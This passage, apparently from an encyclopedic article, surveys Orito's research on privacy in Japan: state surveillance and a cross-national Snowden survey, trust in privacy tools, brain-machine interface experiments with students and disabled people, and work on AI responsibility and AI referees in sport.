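Orito has written less about surveillance by the state. In 2010 she and Murata argued that Japan's pursuit of complete security through cameras, smart cards and mobile phones would create new risks. In a 2013 paper, Orito, Murata and Chung Ah Young examined My Number, Japan's national identification number. They accepted that its designers had considered privacy but warned that it could worsen discrimination already built into the family registration system. They also looked at the risks to foreign residents.

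The group's largest study in this area surveyed students in eight countries about Edward Snowden's revelations, in October and November 2014. Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, had given newspapers documents in 2013 that described mass surveillance by American and British agencies. In Japan the group collected 1,820 questionnaires and interviewed 56 people. *Following Snowden Around the World*, by Adams, Murata and colleagues, compared the countries using a smaller Japanese sample of 1,581. The table gives the share of students who had heard of the revelations and their average concern about threats to their privacy, with higher scores meaning more concern.

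| Country | Had heard of the revelations | Concern about companies | Concern about government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 97.4% | 2.03 | 1.94 |
| Sweden | 94.2% | 1.79 | 1.67 |
| China | 76.4% | 2.10 | 1.35 |
| New Zealand | 70.7% | 1.77 | 1.75 |
| Spain | 59.3% | 1.97 | 1.87 |
| Mexico | 46.7% | 1.62 | 1.71 |
| Taiwan | 46.5% | 1.98 | 1.72 |
| Japan | 43.8% | 1.71 | 1.19 |

Nearly three quarters of the Japanese students who had heard of the revelations knew "little" or "not much" about them. The group concluded that Snowden had hardly changed young people's attitudes in Japan, mainly because they knew little about him and had high confidence in government agencies. It called for schools to teach more about privacy, liberty and national security.

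Japan stands out for its low concern about government, but not for its low awareness. Awareness was almost as low in Taiwan and Mexico, perhaps because a story about American and British spies had less coverage in all three places.

The survey is also the best test of the 2005 claim that Japanese people attach less importance to privacy, and its results are mixed. Japanese students gave the right to privacy the lowest average importance of the eight groups, but the difference from Germans, who are not generally considered indifferent to privacy, was not statistically significant. Only five Japanese students said that the right was not important at all. The Japanese students also rated their own understanding of the right lowest, which fits what Orito and Murata wrote about *puraibashi*. When they explained why privacy matters, they mostly mentioned concrete harm to themselves or to friends,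 family and colleagues, such as losing money. Only a small minority mentioned civil liberties.

The survey could easily have missed real differences between countries, because it included only 76 students in Germany and 61 in New Zealand. It also sampled only students, and older Japanese people may well trust the government more or less than students do.

### Attitudes to privacy tools

More recently, Bracamonte, Orito and colleagues (2024), in *Perception of Privacy Tools for Social Media*, examined what Japanese users think of tools that automatically detect private details in a post. Awkwardly, such a tool has to read everything a person writes in order to warn them. The team analysed users' opinions qualitatively and compared their concerns with those about an app unrelated to privacy.

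The awkward feature mattered less than one might expect. Users rarely raised concerns specific to the tool, and their views of the two kinds of app did not differ markedly. A general distrust of apps and developers influenced them more. A company that wants people in Japan to use a privacy tool would therefore have to earn their trust first, and explaining how the tool works may not be enough.

This finding fits the 2009 argument better than the 2005 one. People who distrust any unfamiliar company that handles their information do not seem to regard privacy as a foreign idea, and their wariness resembles the suspicion of outsiders that Adams and colleagues described. But the 2024 study covered only Japanese users, and distrust of app developers is hardly unique to Japan. The study supports the claim that people in Japan care about their information, but it does not show that Japanese culture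 is the reason.

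## Brain-machine interfaces and AI

Since 2020, Orito has studied brain-machine interfaces (BMIs) that collect personal data directly from the brain. Some BMIs use electrodes surgically implanted in the head. Orito's group controls a robotic arm with a non-invasive BMI, an electroencephalography (EEG) headset that detects the brain's electrical activity through the scalp.

The headset's software records one person's signals while that person imagines an action, then compares new signals with the recording. The arm moves if the match is close enough, but the headset cannot read a thought such as "move the arm".

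### From cyborg surveys to experiments

The group came to BMIs through its work on cyborg technology. In November and December 2016, Murata, Orito and four colleagues surveyed Japanese university students about wearable and implanted devices. According to the abstract that Ehime University publishes, the students had relatively little resistance to using wearables or implants to improve their physical ability or intellectual power, but they questioned the morality of implants. Men and women differed significantly in several attitudes.

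These answers are compatible, because people are often willing to use things they have moral doubts about. A student might disapprove of memory implants and still want one if everyone else taking the exam had one. Low resistance to using implants is therefore weak evidence that people in Japan approve of them.

Murata led that survey, and Orito was the fourth of six authors. The group continued with a 2018 paper on how far athletes can become cyborgs. The group later compared interviews with experts in Japan, Britain and Spain about the risks of wearable and implanted devices, according to Ehime University's report on Orito's 2022 grant.

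Orito took the lead when the group moved from surveys to experiments. Few healthy people have used a BMI or see any need for one, so a questionnaire would mostly collect guesses. She wanted people to try one before giving their views. Her questions included who is responsible when a BMI malfunctions, whether brain signals are sensitive personal data, and whether anyone may use them to detect lies. She also asked who should have access to implants and whether an employer may require one.

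### The "psychokinesis machine"

Orito, Yamamoto and colleagues ran the first experiment at Meiji University in February 2020 and reported it that year in *The Ethical Aspects of a "Psychokinesis Machine"*. The participants were five healthy commerce students, one woman and four men, aged 21 or 22. Each followed the same procedure with a commercial EEG headset and a small robotic arm.

1. The student relaxed while the software recorded their brain signals.
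2. The student imagined pushing a small box on a computer screen away from them, and the software recorded those signals too.
3. The student relaxed again, and then imagined pushing the robotic arm.
4. If the new signals were similar enough to the recorded "pushing" signals, the arm turned away from the student.

The students did this several times, and the researchers interviewed them before, during and after. On one attempt, the researchers had programmed the arm to turn towards the student instead, to imitate a malfunction.

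All five students blamed themselves. One thought she had moved her hands, and another thought he had become impatient. A third suspected that the system had read his unconscious mind. "I don't think the robot made a mistake," said a fourth. Only one student considered that someone might have programmed the movement, and he dismissed the idea.

The software had learned only two states, relaxed and pushing, so the students could not have brought the arm towards them, whatever they thought. If people who buy a BMI react in the same way, they may not report its faults, and the manufacturer may never have to take responsibility for them.

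However, Orito and colleagues warned that their explanations or the experimental setting might have produced this result. That seems quite likely, because people who have just learned that a machine responds to their brain will naturally suspect their brain when the machine goes wrong. A better test would be to tell half the participants beforehand that the arm sometimes fails, and compare the two halves.

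It is also unclear how much control the students had over the arm. One had no sense of operating it and joked that it "likes a perverse person", because it moved when he was not trying. The woman, a dancer, felt she could not operate it without making a pushing motion with her hands. Another student found that it moved as soon as he closed his eyes. Orito and colleagues thought such reports might help researchers understand how bodily movement is related to brain function. But EEG headsets also pick up electrical activity from the eyes and muscles, and closing the eyes changes the brain's rhythms, so a simpler explanation may be that some of the arm's movements had little to do with an imagined push.

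The students disagreed about whether the arm had enhanced their abilities. One felt that it had, but another felt that his physical ability had decreased because he had not used his body to move it. The dancer said the arm was more like "my buddy" than a part of her body.

Most participants did not regard their brain signals as sensitive data. One said he would provide his for a suitable price. The main exception was a student who thought it would be terrible if other people used his signals to evaluate him. He objected more to this use of the data than to their collection, which fits Murata and Orito's earlier proposal to define privacy as control over use. Orito and colleagues suspected that the others found it hard to imagine how anyone could invade their privacy with such data. If so, the participants' consent to the collection of brain data may not mean much.

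Orito spoke at the CPDP conference in Brussels in 2023. Her CPDP biography lists her interests as companies' use of personal information and the protection of privacy and freedom, but does not mention brain-machine interfaces.

Four of the five students wanted legal restrictions on BMIs, while the dancer preferred to let companies set their own standards. When the researchers asked about implants, one student worried about soldiers who feel no pain and about a gap between people who could and could not afford a chip. Another said he never wanted one, but added, "If I can't live without it, then I will use." His answer shows how the students in the 2016 survey could doubt the morality of implants and still be ready to use them.

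Orito and colleagues thought the students expressed their views on BMIs more concretely than they would have in a questionnaire or interview alone. This is plausible, but the study had no comparison group of students who answered the same questions without trying the headset.

### Experiments with disabled people

The students did not need a robotic arm, so the group turned to people who might need one and to people who work with them. Orito is first author of every study in the table.

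| Published | Participants | Date of study |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Five commerce students | February 2020 |
| 2021 | Two social welfare professionals | 2020–2021 |
| 2022 | Two people who became disabled later in life | 2021 |
| 2024 | Two people disabled from birth | February and March 2023 |
| 2025 | People with and without disabilities (questionnaire) | Not known |

The professionals were almost certainly a worker in a support service for disabled people and a researcher in social security law, both of whom Orito mentions in *Ethical considerations on BMI (Brain Machine Interface)*, her report to the Hitachi Foundation. The report covers the first nine participants, including the students and the first two disabled people.

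The disabled participants and those who support disabled people had high hopes that BMIs would help people who cannot move their limbs communicate and manage everyday activities. Several also pointed out that disabled people currently have few chances to use a BMI, so experiments like these should look for unnoticed risks.

Orito identified several such risks. A BMI might change how disabled people see themselves, how carers see their role, and how the two get on. It might also affect a person's dignity and ability to make their own decisions, and some people might not be able to get one. She added that designers need to consider that disabled people experience their bodies differently from non-disabled people and from one another.

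She also suggested that people in Japan may feel particularly uneasy about artificial changes to the human body. The 2016 survey only partly supports this, since the students had moral doubts about implants but little resistance to using them.

#### Expectations and actual use

Another concern in the 2022 paper was the gap between what people expect from a BMI and what they get. In the 2020 experiment, students needed a training session and several attempts to turn an arm in one direction. Someone who had seen only a news report of a patient lifting a cup might expect far more, and might agree to implant surgery on that basis. Orito and her co-authors concluded that engineers, policymakers, researchers and disabled people need to talk to one another while such devices are still in development.

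There is some evidence of the same problem in Europe. In *Disabled People at the forefront of new technology*, Nguyen describes a survey of 32 disabled adults from across the continent. Nguyen's thesis on the survey reports a "concerning level" of therapeutic misconception about brain implant trials, meaning that people falsely expected to benefit personally from taking part. This survey was also small, but its results make it less likely that the gap is unique to two people in Matsuyama.

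#### Disability from birth

Both disabled participants in 2021 had acquired their disabilities, and they told the researchers that a study like this should include people disabled from birth. The difference might matter because someone who lost the use of an arm at 30 can compare a robotic arm with the one they remember using, while someone who never had that ability may have built their habits and sense of self around other ways of doing things.

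Orito, Yamamoto and colleagues took the advice for *Is a Brain Machine Interface Useful for People with Disabilities?* (2024). They repeated the robotic arm experiment and the interviews with two people who have spinal muscular atrophy, a condition that makes the muscles weaken and waste away. Both use wheelchairs and need 24-hour care. The man, in his forties, can move only his right thumb, which he uses to operate a smartphone. He uses a computer with his jaw and breath. The woman, in her thirties, can move her hands and neck freely but has a respiratory illness.

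They thought a BMI would be useful for calling a carer in an emergency, operating computers and phones, and communicating. None of these uses requires a robotic arm. The man can already operate a computer and a phone, so for him a BMI would have to work better than the equipment he has.

He also thought BMIs would be better used to help carers, by reducing their physical burden and improving their working conditions. The woman saw an advantage for privacy, because human carers can let private details slip, whereas a computer would not if it protected the data properly. She trusted her own carers, but she thought BMIs would suit disabled people who want to live independently and do not want close relationships with their carers.

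Her point complicates Orito's earlier work on privacy, in which the threat usually comes from organisations that collect data. Someone who needs care day and night has already lost a lot of privacy to other people, and might regain some of it by using a machine.

Even so, neither participant wanted machines to replace human carers. The man said that when a machine cared for him, his own emotions seemed to disappear and he became an "emotionless machine" too. The woman disliked the idea of a system treating her intentions as "code", and said it would be sad to receive support as if she were an object. These comments are the clearest evidence in the studies for Orito's concern about identity and relationships.

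Both worried about malfunctions and power failures, and wanted several layers of backup. The man feared that surgery for an implant would further damage his body. He was happy for researchers to use his data to develop better devices, but the woman objected to third parties having hers and to anyone predicting her intentions from it without her agreement.

Orito and colleagues argued more broadly that disabled people are often cut off from education and ordinary communication, which makes it hard for them to decide for themselves whether to use such technology. If this is right, a signed consent form is not enough to show that someone has made a free choice. But a claim about disabled people in general needs more evidence than two interviews.

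#### What so few participants can support

Interviews with two people can establish that a concern exists and disprove a sweeping assumption. The 2023 interviews, for example, showed that not every disabled person would prefer a machine to a carer. The participants' reasons are also useful, because a researcher who had never needed care might not have thought of them.

The interviews cannot show how common these views are. They also cannot show that being disabled from birth explains a difference between the 2021 and 2023 participants, because the four people had different conditions and circumstances. Even the two people with spinal muscular atrophy disagreed about privacy.

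Larger surveys can estimate how widespread a worry is. In *Do Publics Share Experts' Concerns about Brain–Computer Interfaces?*, Sample, Sattler and colleagues surveyed 1,403 people in Germany, Canada and Spain. But respondents to such surveys usually have no experience of the device, which is the problem Orito's experiments were meant to solve.

Her group has since combined the two approaches. In the 2022 fiscal year it began to develop a questionnaire for disabled people and, according to Ehime University, planned to get comments on it from other researchers and welfare workers. At ETHICOMP in September 2025 the group presented a survey of people with and without disabilities on the social risks of BMIs. The survey allows a direct comparison between disabled and non-disabled people, for which the earlier experiments were too small.

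*Brain-Machine Interface Usage for People with Disabilities* (Orito, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) also addressed the expected benefits and possible risks for disabled people. Orito's current project concentrates on people with muscular dystrophy or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. According to KAKEN (2025), it concerns BMIs that let people operate computers and aims to improve their daily activities and quality of life. Operating a computer is closer to what the participants in 2023 wanted than using a robotic arm.

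### Artificial intelligence

Orito has written less about AI, and mostly as a co-author. At ETHICOMP in 2020, the group presented a paper on an AI-driven society "where no one is responsible" and another on an AI-based medical information system in the city of Tamba. The first title, like the BMI experiment of that year, raises the issue of who should be responsible for a machine's mistakes.

The group's clearest findings on AI come from a survey about sport, which Murata led with Orito as second author and Fukuta as third. They collected 297 valid responses online between May and July 2021 and asked mainly whether AI should replace human referees, umpires and judges. According to the abstract that Ehime University publishes, attitudes were positive overall, and a large majority thought AI would help sport to develop. The researchers concluded that using AI could be socially acceptable in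 sport and other fields, but they also found objections they considered too substantial to ignore, including objections to replacing human officials.

People can consistently hold both views. A tennis fan may welcome a system that shows whether a ball was out and still want a human umpire to decide whether a player has behaved badly. The two people with spinal muscular atrophy similarly wanted machines to help them but not to replace their carers. The comparison is only suggestive, because a bad decision in a match matters much less than bad care.

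Orito has also joined two KAKENHI projects on AI that colleagues lead. Asai's "AI and Ethics for Children" ran from 2020 to the 2024 fiscal year. NII's keywords for Orito's joint projects include children's well-being, childcare and social robots, which probably come from this project. Its findings are less clear. NII appears to credit the project with several of Orito's publications, including the survey on AI in sport, the spinal muscular atrophy study and a paper on older people during the pandemic. None of these is about children, so the grant seems to have also supported the group's wider research.

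Murata's 2023–2025 project compares AI ethics across countries from a business perspective. Its keywords probably include accountability, AI governance, competition, and "black box" systems, whose workings people cannot inspect. Competition is important because companies that develop AI face a great deal of it, and Murata's earlier work did not explain why a company under competitive pressure would choose to behave ethically.

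Work published under Orito's name covers who is responsible for what AI does, whether it should replace human judgement, and how it affects patients, children and customers. No title on Ehime University's list of her papers mentions language models or generative AI. Her most developed argument about automated systems is still one from 2011, before most people would have called such systems AI. Writing about dataveillance, she argued that companies' systems can limit what people see without their noticing.

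In December 2025 Orito gave a talk on combining BMIs with AI, her two recent interests. The two already overlap, since the software that classifies brain signals often uses machine learning. A more capable system could guess what a user wants from a weak or unclear signal, which would make a BMI much more useful to someone who can move only a thumb. It would also be harder to tell whether the user or the software had chosen the action.
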